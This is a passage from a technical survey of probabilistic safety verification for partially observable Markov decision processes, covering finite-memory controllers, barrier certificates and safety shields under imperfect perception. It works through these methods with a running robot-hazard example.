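This can give the wrong safety probability. Suppose the robot remembers only its last two readings and goes when they agree. With a fixed guess of 50–50 before the window, the windowed model gives a failure probability of 1/82, the same as for the counter. The true probability, given by the product chain, is 19/910, or about 2.1%. It is higher because a robot that has seen "left", "right", "right" goes left, although "right" leads by only one and the risk of a collision is 10%, whereas the counter would wait. A policy found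 on a windowed model therefore needs checking on the original POMDP, using the product chain.

The error is small if old information soon stops mattering. Control theorists call the belief calculation a *filter*, and the filter is *stable* if two observers who start with different beliefs but receive the same observations eventually reach nearly the same belief. (The wrong starting belief must not rule out a state that is actually possible.) Kara and Yüksel give a condition under which the expected distance between the two beliefs shrinks by a constant factor at each step:

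$$\rho = (1 - m_P)(2 - m_O) < 1 .$$

Here $m_P$ measures how much the next-state distributions from two different states overlap, in the worst case over states and actions. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. $m_O$ measures the same for the observations that two states produce.

For a robot that only looks, $m_O = 0.2$, because each reading has probability at least 0.1 wherever the hazard is. The hazard never moves, so $m_P = 0$ and $\rho = 1.8$, which gives no bound. If the hazard changed sides between looks with probability 0.3, $m_P$ would be 0.6 and $\rho$ would be 0.72. Old readings would then soon be out of date, so forgetting them would do little harm. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a robot that keeps looking will eventually correct a wrong initial guess even if the hazard never moves.

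For discounted costs, combining two of Kara and Yüksel's results shows that the policy computed on the finite model costs at most

$$\frac{4\,c_{\max}}{(1-\lambda)^2}\,\rho^{N}$$

more than the best policy on average, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step and $\lambda$ is the discount factor. The error falls exponentially as the window grows, but the number of possible windows rises exponentially. With $\rho = 0.72$, $\lambda = 0.99$ and costs between 0 and 1, the total cost is at most 100. Bringing the bound below 1 takes 33 readings, and there are more than eight billion sequences of 33 readings. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

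*Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel, 2025) extends the method to continuous sensor readings by sorting them into finitely many bins. Its bounds are also for discounted costs.

### Why the bound doesn't cover safety without a time limit

With a time limit of $H$ steps, a window that holds the whole history introduces no error. For shorter windows, summing the errors over $H$ steps instead of discounting them should give a similar bound that gets worse as $H$ grows. Without a time limit or a discount, the sum can be infinite. A discount factor close to 1 makes the discounted bound as useless as the one for cells of beliefs.

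Safety also conflicts with the stability condition. The usual encoding has a failure state that the process can never leave, and p-safety adds a second such state for leaving the working space safely. These two states have no next states in common, so $m_P = 0$. Since $m_O$ is at most 1, $\rho$ is at least 1 and the condition fails whatever the quality of the sensors.

Long-run average cost has no discount either, and it can represent safety. If each step in the failure state costs 1 and every other step costs 0, the expected average is the probability of ever failing. Kara and Yüksel have a result for average cost, but its conditions imply that the best achievable cost is the same from every starting point. Those conditions fail in a safety problem, where the best achievable cost is 1 from the failure state and 0 once the process has got past the hazard. A finite-window policy can still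 be very safe in practice, but these theorems can't be used to prove it, whereas the product chain can be used to prove it for one controller at a time.

### One controller for many models

A product chain is only as accurate as the POMDP it is built from. If the robot's sensor is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the counter that stops at 2 fails with probability 1/17, or about 5.9%, instead of 1.2%. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, look for a single controller that works for every model in a set. A *hidden-model POMDP* is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions or rewards. One of them is the real model throughout, but the controller isn't told which. The multi-environment MDPs of van der Vegt and colleagues are similar, except that the controller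 observes the state.

A controller's score is its result in the worst model of the set. Galesloot and colleagues improve the controller by repeatedly finding the model in which it does worst and adjusting its action and memory probabilities to do better there. Checking every model separately would take too long, so they merge those in which an action has the same effect. For example, moving away from the starting cell may have the same result wherever the obstacle is. PAYNT then uses this combined description to find the worst model.

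In the introductory example, an obstacle is in one of three places and wind sometimes blows the robot off course. A controller designed for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the other models. The method finds a controller with two memory states that hits the obstacle with probability at most about 2% in all three models.

The score is a valid guarantee for every model in the set. But improving the controller for one model can make it worse for another, so the method keeps the best controller it has found, which may not be the best possible. On the largest benchmark, with about 131,000 models, the best competing method reached 64% of this method's score. Results on smaller sets were mixed. On one with 1,600 models, running the method on ten randomly chosen models gave a controller that scored 23% better on the full set than running it on all 1,600, perhaps because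 checking every model left less time to improve the controller. All the tests were simulations with finitely many states, and Galesloot says in AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) that real-world use will require handling continuous states.

The choice of models matters as much as the method. A counter that stops at 4 fails with probability at most 1/257 if the sensor is right either 80% or 90% of the time. If the set also includes a faulty sensor that always repeats its first reading, no controller can bring the worst case below 10%, because later readings add no information. If the designers leave out the faulty sensor, the 1/257 bound still holds for the models they listed, but a robot with that fault will hit the hazard one time in ten.

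## Hitting probabilities and barrier certificates

Bujorianu and colleagues set out the equations for p-safety in a Markov chain, such as the one that a POMDP forms with a finite-state controller. They also show how to use a function called a barrier certificate to bound the solution without solving the equations. Only some certificates for an MDP also cover a controller that can't see the state.

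### The equations for p-safety

Let $D$ be the working state space, with the unsafe set $U$ inside it. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that a chain starting in $s$ hits $U$ before it leaves $D$. From any other state in $D$, the chain takes one step and then faces the risk of the state it has landed in, so

$$q(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,q(s') \;\text{ for } s \in D \setminus U, \qquad q = 1 \text{ on } U, \qquad q = 0 \text{ outside } D .$$

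This is a Dirichlet problem, in which we look for a function that has fixed values on the boundary and whose value everywhere else is a weighted average of its values one step away.

Consider the robot that counts its readings and goes when the counter reaches 2 or −2. If the hazard is on the left, reaching −2 means a collision and reaching 2 means getting past. The equations for the three values in between are

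$$q(-1) = 0.1 + 0.9\,q(0), \qquad q(0) = 0.1\,q(-1) + 0.9\,q(1), \qquad q(1) = 0.1\,q(0),$$

and their solution is

$$q(-1) = \tfrac{728}{6560}, \qquad q(0) = \tfrac{80}{6560}, \qquad q(1) = \tfrac{8}{6560} .$$

The risk is about 1.2% at the start, 11.1% after a wrong first reading and 0.12% after a correct one. For $p = 0.05$, the counter values 0 and 1 are therefore p-safe and −1 is not. *p-Safe Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Processes* (Wisniewski, Bujorianu and Sloth, 2020) suggests choosing $p$ by multiplying it by the price of the machine and checking whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

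Counting visits gives the same answer. The robot can hit the hazard only from −1, which it visits 0.122 times on average when it starts at 0. On each visit, it has a 10% chance of making the final wrong reading, so the risk is 0.0122.

One can also apply the equations repeatedly, starting from a guess of zero risk everywhere, to find the risk within a time limit. This risk is 1% after two readings, 1.18% after four and 1.21% after six. *EigenSafe* (2025) uses the same recursion for the probability of staying safe and writes it as an operator applied once per time step.

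The equations have a unique solution if the chain is certain to eventually reach $U$ or leave $D$. If the robot kept looking from some state without counting, the equation for that state would be $q = q$, which any number satisfies.

### Bounding the risk without solving the equations

A barrier certificate is a function $h \ge 0$ that is at least 1 on $U$, counts as 0 outside $D$ and satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,h(s') \le h(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in D .$$

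The expected value of $h$ therefore never rises. Suppose the chain starts at $s$ and hits $U$ with probability $q(s)$. The expected value of $h$ when the chain hits $U$ or leaves $D$ is then at least $q(s)$. This expected value can't exceed the starting value $h(s)$, so $q(s) \le h(s)$.

For the counter, $h(c) = 9^{-(c+2)}$ is a certificate. It equals 1 at −2, and its expected value stays the same after each reading. From 0, for example, the expected value after one reading is $0.1 \times \tfrac19 + 0.9 \times \tfrac1{729} = \tfrac1{81} = h(0)$. The risk at the start is therefore at most 1/81, and its true value is 1/82. The same bound holds if the robot waits for the counter to reach 3 or 10 before going right, whereas the exact equations would have to be solved again.

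Bujorianu and colleagues show that a linear program can find the best certificate. The program computes the smallest $p$ for which some certificate is at most $p$ on every starting state. This $p$ equals the highest hitting probability among those states, so in a finite chain the best certificate gives an exact bound. Adding certificates, scaling one up, or taking the smaller of two at each state also gives a certificate.

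Certificates are easy to check and worth checking. An example in the paper assigns 0.1 to a state where the expected next value is 0.11, which breaks the rule that the value must not increase in expectation. Raising 0.1 to 0.12 fixes this.

### Letting the controller choose

In an MDP, every policy has its own hitting probabilities. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Markov Decision Processes*, compute these with dynamic programming and minimise an expected cost subject to a safety constraint. Wisniewski and Bujorianu had developed the same approach in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, where the lowest achievable risk satisfies

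$$q^*(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,q^*(s') .$$

The controller can choose the safest action in each state separately, because all that matters about the next state is its $q^*$.

Finding the p-safe policy with the *lowest cost* is harder, because the risk the controller can take in one state depends on the risks it takes elsewhere. Wisniewski and Bujorianu minimise the cost plus a penalty proportional to the probability of hitting the unsafe set. They prove that the right penalty weight recovers the constrained minimum when the controller may randomise.

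Suppose the chance of a collision may be at most 5% and the robot should take as few readings as possible on average. With a penalty of 1 per reading and about 16.4 per collision, going with a lead of one is as good as waiting for a lead of two, so the robot can mix the two. Going with a lead of one about 38% of the time, as before, meets the limit with an average of 1.8 readings, the fewest possible.

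Here the state is the robot's own counter, which represents the belief. More generally, beliefs can serve as states in any finite POMDP with a known starting belief, because only countably many beliefs are reachable and *Safe Dynamic Programming* allows countably many states. The equations then describe the belief MDP, but that does not mean infinitely many of them can be solved.

According to *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a linear-programming algorithm by Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) handles undiscounted reach-avoid safety when the transition probabilities have to be learned.

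Wisniewski and Bujorianu also propose a state-by-state test. A policy is *$r$-relatively safe* (they write $q$ for $r$) if, in every state, the chance that the next step hits the forbidden set is at most $r$ times the chance that it reaches the target. Summing this inequality over all visits shows that such a policy is p-safe with $p = r/(1+r)$.

A system can fail the relative safety test even when its overall risk is low. The counter's risk from the start is only 1.2%, but it fails for every $r$ because at −1 it has a 10% chance of a collision at the next step and no chance of getting past. The paper's lemma reverses the implication, stating that relative safety is necessary for p-safety. The counter is a counterexample to that claim, but the lemma's proof does support the claim that relative safety is sufficient.

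### When a certificate on states covers a belief

Bujorianu, Caulfield, Pym and Wisniewski asked at the 2023 European Control Conference how safety carries over between MDPs and POMDPs. For barrier certificates, part of the answer already follows from Bayes' rule.

To keep the algebra simple, suppose that the process never leaves an unsafe state or a state outside $D$ once it has entered one. Let $h$ be a certificate that doesn't rise in expectation under *any* action:

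$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,h(s') \le h(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a .$$

A controller that can't see the state can't compute $h(s)$, but it can compute the average over its belief, $H(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,h(s)$. After action $a$, the expected value of this average is

$$\sum_z \Pr(z \mid b,a)\, H(b_{a,z}) = \sum_z \sum_{s'} O(z \mid s') \sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s')\,h(s') .$$

The factor $\Pr(z \mid b,a)$ has cancelled the denominator in Bayes' rule. For each $s'$, the probabilities $O(z \mid s')$ add up to 1 over all observations, so the sensor drops out of the formula:

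$$\sum_z \Pr(z \mid b,a)\, H(b_{a,z}) = \sum_s b(s) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,h(s') \;\le\; H(b) .$$

So $H$ doesn't increase in expectation either, for any sensor and any way the controller uses its readings. Since $h$ is at least 1 on $U$, the probability of ever hitting $U$ from the initial belief $b_0$ is at most $H(b_0)$.

This is the same guarantee for every MDP policy, in a form that the controller can update as it runs. Suppose that a collision causes damage with probability 0.2 if the hazard is on the left and 0.1 if it is on the right. These are the values of $h$, and $H$ starts at 0.15. A "left" reading raises $H$ to 0.19 and a "right" reading lowers it to 0.11. Both readings are equally likely, so the average remains 0.15. After each reading, $H$ bounds the risk of damage from then on, whatever policy the controller follows.

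For a fixed finite-state controller, $h$ only has to satisfy the condition for the actions that the controller takes, and it can depend on the memory state too. One can then average the exact hitting probabilities. When the counter is at −1, the belief gives the left side probability 0.1. The risk is 728/6560 if the hazard is on the left and 8/6560 if it is on the right, so the average is

$$0.1 \times \tfrac{728}{6560} + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{6560} = \tfrac{80}{6560} = \tfrac{1}{82} .$$

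The average is also 1/82 when the counter is at 0 or 1. For an observer who can see the hazard, a wrong reading raises the risk from 1.2% to 11.1%, while the robot's own estimate doesn't change.

Wisniewski, Bujorianu and Sloth distinguish *strong* p-safety, which requires every starting state to meet the bound, from *weak* p-safety, which requires only the average over a starting distribution to meet it. For $p = 0.05$, the robot with its counter at −1 is weakly p-safe under its belief, but not strongly p-safe, because the bound fails if the hazard is on the left. A belief supports only weak p-safety unless the bound holds in every state with positive probability under that belief.

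### When each state needs a different action

A certificate for one good MDP policy is easier to find, because each state needs only *some* action under which $h$ does not rise. Such a certificate doesn't generally lift to beliefs. Suppose the robot can see which side the hazard is on. Then $h$ can be 0 everywhere except at a collision, where it is 1, because the robot can keep $h$ at 0 by going to the other side. With a 50–50 belief about the hazard's side, the robot also starts at $H = 0$, but it must choose one action for both cases, and going either way raises the expected value of $H$ to 0.5.

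The exact requirement is weaker than having one action that suits every possible state. Write

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,h(s') - h(s)$$

for the expected change in $h$. An action doesn't raise $H$ in expectation if

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\Delta(s,a) \le 0 .$$

A rise in an unlikely state can therefore be offset by a fall in a likely one. Suppose $h$ is 0.1 before the robot goes, 1 at a collision and 0 once the robot is past. If the belief that the hazard is on the left is 0.9, going right lowers $h$ by 0.1 with probability 0.9 and raises it by 0.9 with probability 0.1. The expected change is zero, so the action is allowed. Looking is always allowed, and going is allowed only if the probability of a collision is at most 0.1. Any policy that obeys this rule hits the hazard with probability at most 0.1. The certificate works even though neither going left nor going right is safe for both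 hazard positions, but it needs accurate probabilities.

Because $H$ averages a function of states, it is linear in the belief, which limits how tight the bound can be. If the robot has no looks left, its lowest possible risk is $\min(b, 1-b)$, where $b$ is its belief that the hazard is on the left. This risk is 0 when the robot is certain of the side and 0.5 when it considers both sides equally likely. A linear function that is at least 0.5 in the middle must average at least 0.5 over the two ends, so it overstates the risk for a robot that knows the side. A tighter bound has to be a curved or kinked function of the belief.

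### Barrier certificates built on beliefs

Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, build such functions directly. They treat the belief as the state of a switched system, which is a system that follows a different update rule depending on a switch. The controller's action sets the switch, and the observation is an input. Their certificate $B(t,b)$ can depend on time and has to satisfy three conditions:

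- $B$ is negative at time 0 for the initial belief.
- At time $\tau$, $B$ is positive for every belief that gives the unsafe states a total probability above $\lambda$.
- Up to time $\tau$, $B$ doesn't rise from one step to the next, for any belief, action or observation.

If such a function exists, no sequence of actions and observations can lead to a belief at time $\tau$ that assigns the unsafe states a probability greater than $\lambda$.

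This is a stricter guarantee than a bound on the average. Suppose the robot gets no signal when it hits the hazard. If it looks twice before going, its overall risk is 0.1, as before, but after two conflicting readings it believes with probability 0.5 that it has collided. It therefore fails the requirement for $\lambda = 0.1$. A robot that looks once meets the requirement, because its belief in a collision is 0.1 after either reading. If collisions did produce a signal, the belief would jump to 1 after any collision, and no policy with any risk would meet the requirement.

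The requirement is also weaker in that it limits only the probability of being in an unsafe state at time $\tau$. This equals the probability of having entered one by then only if the process can't leave again. Ahmadi and colleagues also consider the requirement at every time step, but even this doesn't bound the probability of *ever* entering an unsafe state, because small risks can add up over time.

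To find a certificate, Ahmadi and colleagues search among polynomials. Bayes' rule gives each new belief as one linear function of the old belief divided by another, so multiplying by a power of the denominator turns the conditions into polynomial inequalities. Deciding whether a polynomial is never negative is hard in general. It is enough, however, to write it as a sum of squares, such as

$$x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2 = (x-y)^2 + y^2 .$$

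After fixing the degree of $B$, the designer can search for such sums using standard convex optimisation. A solution proves safety, but the POMDP may still be safe if the search fails, because the certificate may need a higher degree and some non-negative polynomials aren't sums of squares.

The method avoids dividing the space of beliefs into cells, but the computation it requires grows quickly. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables can have $\binom{n+d}{d}$ terms, which is 864,501 for 65 states and degree 4.

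Ahmadi and colleagues try two ways of splitting up the search to make it easier, but neither quite works as stated. One looks for a separate certificate $B_a$ for each action $a$. But the conditions require each $B_a$ not to rise under *any* action, so a single $B_a$ would already prove safety, and finding it is as hard as the original problem.

The other applies to a known policy that divides the beliefs into regions and takes one action in each. It searches for one certificate per region. No condition relates the certificates of different regions, so a belief could cross into a new region and have a positive value under that region's certificate. To prevent this, it would be enough to require that the new certificate's value after the crossing be no higher than the old certificate's value before it.

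The paper applies its methods to scheduling advertisements and to machine teaching, where a teacher chooses examples for a learner. Earlier papers by the group use barrier certificates to verify privacy and to check POMDPs with uncertain models.

### Checking one action at a time

A controller can also skip the search for a polynomial and check each action just before taking it. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, do this with a safety margin $g(b)$ that comes straight from the requirement. If the probability of being in an unsafe state must stay below 5%, for example, the margin can be 0.05 minus that probability. The controller may take an action only if

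$$g(b_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,g(b_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the margin may shrink by at most half in one step. A robot at 1% risk has a margin of four percentage points, so its next belief may have a risk of at most 3%. The margin can approach zero without becoming negative. To combine several requirements, the designer uses the smallest of their margins if all must hold and the largest if one is enough.

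The case study simulates a drone, a small tracked vehicle and a modified Segway, which share all their observations without delay. The drone is good at locating a sample, and the tracked vehicle is good at judging the terrain. The Segway has to fetch the sample without entering a cell that it can't cross. Each robot can stay put or move in one of four directions, which gives $5^3 = 125$ joint actions. The filter allows a planned action if it passes the check, and otherwise replaces it with the permitted action whose immediate reward is closest to the planned action's. The check needs only the beliefs about the Segway and the terrain, because the others don't affect safety.

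The original plan took the Segway towards dangerous ground. The filter rejected that move, and the Segway reached the sample by a longer route along a wall. The original plan also succeeded in the simulation, where the robots moved exactly as intended. The experiment therefore shows that the filter changes the route, but it doesn't show how many accidents the filter prevents.

As written, the algorithm also checks each candidate action by updating the belief with the observation it already has, but the robot receives the observation an action produces only after taking that action. To guarantee safety, an action would have to pass the check for every observation it might produce. There may be no such action, and the algorithm doesn't specify what to do in that case.

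Even with that change, the 95% requirement applies to each move separately. If each move carried an independent 5% risk of entering a cell the Segway couldn't cross, the probability of entering one within ten moves would be about 40%. A safety guarantee for the whole mission needs a limit on the total risk, which the margin for a single move doesn't provide.

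## Adapting a shield built for full observation to imperfect perception

Engineers often have a shield for the fully observed system before they know how accurate its sensors will be. The shield lists the permitted actions $\nu(s)$ for every state $s$, and computing it requires only the MDP. On the real machine, the state may come from a neural network that processes camera images and sometimes gets the state wrong. In the hazard example, a shield that treated the latest reading as correct lost its guarantee, and one that allowed for every possible error never let the robot move. Two shields from 2025 and 2026 are designed to avoid both problems by accounting for how often perception is wrong.

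### What the shield guarantees with perfect perception

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, begin with an agent that sees the true state. For each state and action they compute

$$\sigma(s,a) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s'}(\text{enter } U \text{ within } n \text{ steps}),$$

which is the lowest risk the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$. The shield permits $a$ if $\sigma(s,a) \le \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now a limit on risk and not a discount factor. Scarbro and colleagues prove that an agent that takes only permitted actions, even the worst of them, enters $U$ within $n'$ steps with probability at most

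$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{n'} .$$

This is because $\sigma(s,a)$ is at least the probability that the next state is unsafe. A permitted action therefore leads into $U$ in one step with probability at most $\lambda$, and the agent avoids $U$ at each step with probability at least $1-\lambda$. Over 20 steps, the risk of entering $U$ is at most about 18% for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 88% for $\lambda = 0.1$.

The bound doesn't depend on the lookahead $n$, so looking further ahead doesn't improve it. Suppose a state has one perfectly safe action and one that enters $U$ with probability $\lambda$. The calculation of $\sigma$ assumes the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on, so the shield permits the risky action every time. An agent that always takes it fails with probability exactly $1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}$.

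The theorem assumes that the shield permits some action in the starting state and that the agent never reaches a stuck state, where the shield permits nothing. The second assumption is strong. Suppose the risk limit is 10%, and an action leads with probability 0.99 to a state where even the best action carries a 10.05% risk, and otherwise to a perfectly safe state. The action's risk is 9.95%, so the shield permits it, and 99% of the time the agent then gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues give a model in which the probability of getting stuck comes arbitrarily close to 1. The elimination method for belief supports avoids this by deleting every support without a permitted action, but this shield has no such step.

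Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state, so they always allowed at least one action. They gave no overall safety bound, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. A designer who wants a bound therefore has to accept some risk of reaching a state where the shield allows no action, even when perception is perfect.

### Replacing one estimate with a set of states

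To handle perception errors, Scarbro and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a classifier's single answer into a set of answers with a known hit rate. Suppose the designers have 999 labelled images that they didn't use for training. They score each one by how badly the classifier's output fits the true state. For a 95% hit rate, they take the 950th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

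If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true state is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It is therefore within the cut-off with probability at least 0.95. In general, if $C(o)$ is the set of states for image $o$,

$$\Pr(s \in C(o)) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

The conformal shield permits an action only if the original shield permits it in every state of the set:

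$$\hat{\nu}(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \nu(s) .$$

Whenever the set contains the true state, the original shield would also have permitted any action that passes. The method doesn't need a model of how a state produces an image, which would be extremely hard to write for a camera.

In the hazard example, a reading is right 90% of the time. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the set can contain only the reported side, and the shield lets the robot go to the other side. For $\alpha = 0.05$, a single reading isn't reliable enough, so the set contains both sides and the shield blocks both moves. Ten matching readings in a row don't change this, because each set depends only on the latest reading.

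### The shield changes the data it was calibrated on

Scarbro and colleagues aim to guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, an action that passes the shield satisfies $\sigma(s,a) \le \lambda$. They call this *local* safety because it concerns one step and assumes perfect perception afterwards. The abstract describes the construction as "resulting in local safety", but the body of the paper presents the guarantee only as a goal for future work.

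The hit rate may not hold for the shielded agent, because it is an average over calibration data that initially comes from an unshielded agent picking its actions at random. The shielded agent acts differently, so it visits different states. Suppose the set contains the true state for every image taken near the centre of a taxiway and for none taken near its edge. If 95% of the calibration images come from near the centre, the hit rate is 95%, but it drops to 50% for an agent that spends half its time near the edge.

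Even with matching data, the guarantee would limit only how often, out of all steps, the shield permits an action it should block, not what share of the permitted actions are bad. Suppose that on 80% of steps the set contains every state and the shield blocks every action. On the other 20%, the set contains a single state, which is correct half the time. The set then contains the true state on 90% of all steps, but the agent acts only when the set is small, and the shield uses the wrong state on half of those steps.

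Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the shielded agent, recalibrating, and repeating. But each recalibration changes the shield, which changes the data again. Researchers who plan robots' movements around other agents have the same problem. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls it an endogenous distribution shift, because the controller's caution changes how the other agents behave. The paper looks for a safety margin that stays valid once their behaviour has settled.

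*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead enlarges the margin before each change of policy. If $q_j$ is the calibrated error bound for the current policy, the next one has to be safe with the margin

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + M_{j+1},$$

where $M_{j+1}$ limits how much the change of policy can increase the errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset and assumes that designers can bound the change in error between any two policies that start from the same state. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), methods that only prove convergence to a stable distribution don't guarantee the hit rate after each update along the way.

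These offsets suit errors that grow gradually, such as the distance between a predicted and an actual position. An image classifier can output a completely different label after a small movement of the camera, so a useful bound may be much harder to find. Scarbro and colleagues also leave open a *global* guarantee for the conformal shield, meaning a bound like $1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}$ on the risk of a whole run.

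### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested the conformal shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stands in for an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. A network sorts each camera image into one of five positions and three headings, which gives 15 states. The robot can go straight, left or right, and 10% of the time wind or a faulty actuator makes it do one of the other two. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The researchers collected 5,500 images and set aside 15% of them for calibration.

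They calculated the failure rates instead of counting them in simulated runs. They tabulated how often each true state led to each predicted set, added these frequencies to an MDP, and used the model checker PRISM to compute the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing up to 30 steps. The calculation covered agents that choose the worst permitted action, a random one or the safest one. It treats perception errors at successive steps as independent once the states are known, although two pictures of the same patch of tarmac may well cause the same error.

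The original shield, which trusted the network's single best guess, never got stuck because it permitted at least one action in every state. With a 95% hit rate, the conformal shield seldom got stuck and completed more runs than the original. With hit rates of 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger and the agent failed less often, but it was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs. Failures fell partly because runs ended early, and an agent that has stopped can't leave the taxiway.

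Tightening the risk limit $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.1 also made the agent get stuck more often. At the 95% hit rate, this increase was small and failures fell, so the tighter limit was filtering out dangerous actions as well as ending runs.

How much a stuck state matters depends on what the agent does next. It might take another picture, stop or call a human operator, but the study doesn't model any of these. Stopping is reasonable for an aircraft on an empty taxiway but a poor choice for one crossing an active runway.

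### Keeping a range of beliefs

The conformal shield uses only the latest image. Scarbro and colleagues (2025) avoided POMDP shields partly because these require a model of how states produce observations. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) get around this requirement by treating the camera and the network as a single sensor that outputs a label. They record only the probability $O(z \mid s)$ that state $s$ produces label $z$.

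These probabilities don't depend on how often the agent visits each state, so they stay the same when the policy changes. This is their main advantage over an average hit rate, but it holds only if the model's states describe the situation in enough detail. For example, if the state "left of centre" covers a metre of taxiway and a new policy keeps the aircraft at the outer edge of that metre, the error rate for that state may change.

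The designers estimate each probability from labelled images and calculate a confidence interval for it with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of samples. For example, if a sensor gave the right reading in 90 of 100 tests, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 0.824 to 0.951. The designers limit the chance that any interval is wrong by adding up the chances that each one is wrong. A model with 16 states and 16 labels has a table of 256 probabilities, so 95% confidence in the whole table requires about 99.98% confidence in each entry, which makes the intervals wider and the shield stricter.

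The guarantee also requires conditions in use to resemble those in the tests. If the designers took all their images in daylight, the error rates at night may be well outside the intervals. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* proposes checking such a perception model before and during use. Unlike the error rates, the transition probabilities must be known exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the agent sees the state but must learn the transition probabilities.

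When error rates are known only as intervals, a history no longer determines a single belief. Each sensor model that fits the intervals gives its own belief, and the exact set of these beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to store. The shield therefore keeps an *envelope*, a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After every action and label, linear programs compute new bounds that are guaranteed to contain all possible beliefs.

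The prediction step of Bayes' rule is already linear, but the weighting step multiplies two unknowns: the predicted probability $y$ of a state and the probability $w$ that the state produces the label. If $y \ge L$ and $w \ge w^-$, then $(y-L)(w-w^-) \ge 0$, so the product $u = yw$ satisfies

$$u \ge w^- y + L w - L w^- .$$

Four inequalities of this kind replace the product with a slightly larger region that a linear program can handle. Rescaling the variables then removes the division in the normalising step. Because the region contains every exact value of the product, the approximation may block a safe action but can't allow one that fails the exact test.

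An action $a$ passes if, for every belief in the envelope $\hat{B}$, the original shield permits it with probability at least $\beta$:

$$\min_{b \in \hat{B}} \; \sum_{s:\, a \in \nu(s)} b(s) \;\ge\; \beta .$$

### An example with two states

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with a two-state example in which the state never changes. The current envelope puts the probability $b_1$ of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent receives a label that state 1 produces with probability $w_1$ between 0.65 and 0.95, and state 2 with probability $w_2$ between 0.1 and 0.5. State 1 produces the only other label with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, so $w_1$ must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The other label's interval for state 2 likewise narrows $w_2$ to between 0.2 and 0.4.

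The label multiplies the odds of state 1 against state 2 by $w_1/w_2$. The new odds are lowest when $b_1$ and $w_1$ are as small as possible and $w_2$ is as large as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.7}{0.4} = \frac{7}{6}, \qquad \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} = \frac{27}{4} .$$

The new probability of state 1 therefore lies between 7/13, or about 0.538, and 27/31, or about 0.871.

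If an action is safe only in state 1, its score is the lower value, 7/13, so the shield blocks it when $\beta = 0.6$. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a belief of 0.73 and permit it.

In the hazard example, using probabilities lets the robot eventually move, whereas a support-based shield would keep it waiting forever. Suppose tests gave 90 correct readings out of 100 for each side. After one "left" reading, the probability that the hazard is on the left is between 0.824 and 0.951. The lower bound is below $\beta = 0.95$, so the robot may not go right yet. After two "left" readings, the lower bound is 0.956, so the robot may go right.

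### A guarantee that weakens with every step

To turn the test for single actions into a guarantee for a whole run, Scarbro and Mangal add a condition on the original shield. There must be a set $C$ of safe states such that, from any state in $C$, a permitted action keeps the process in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$. If the run starts in $C$ and the agent takes only actions that pass the test, their theorem gives

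$$\Pr(\text{the process stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H ,$$

provided that the intervals contain the true error rates. The designers' chosen confidence level, such as 95%, applies to that condition.

The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, it is about 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.28 after 25. With $\beta = 0.9$, it is 0.12 after 20 steps. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require a $\beta$ of about 0.9995, and the shield would then probably block most actions. Scarbro and Mangal warn that the bound can become meaningless over long horizons.

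The proof in the appendix also has a gap. The shield's test ensures that, given the *history*, the original shield permits the action with probability at least $\beta$. The proof then applies the same bound to runs that have stayed in $C$ so far. The two probabilities can differ because the belief may include runs that have already failed.

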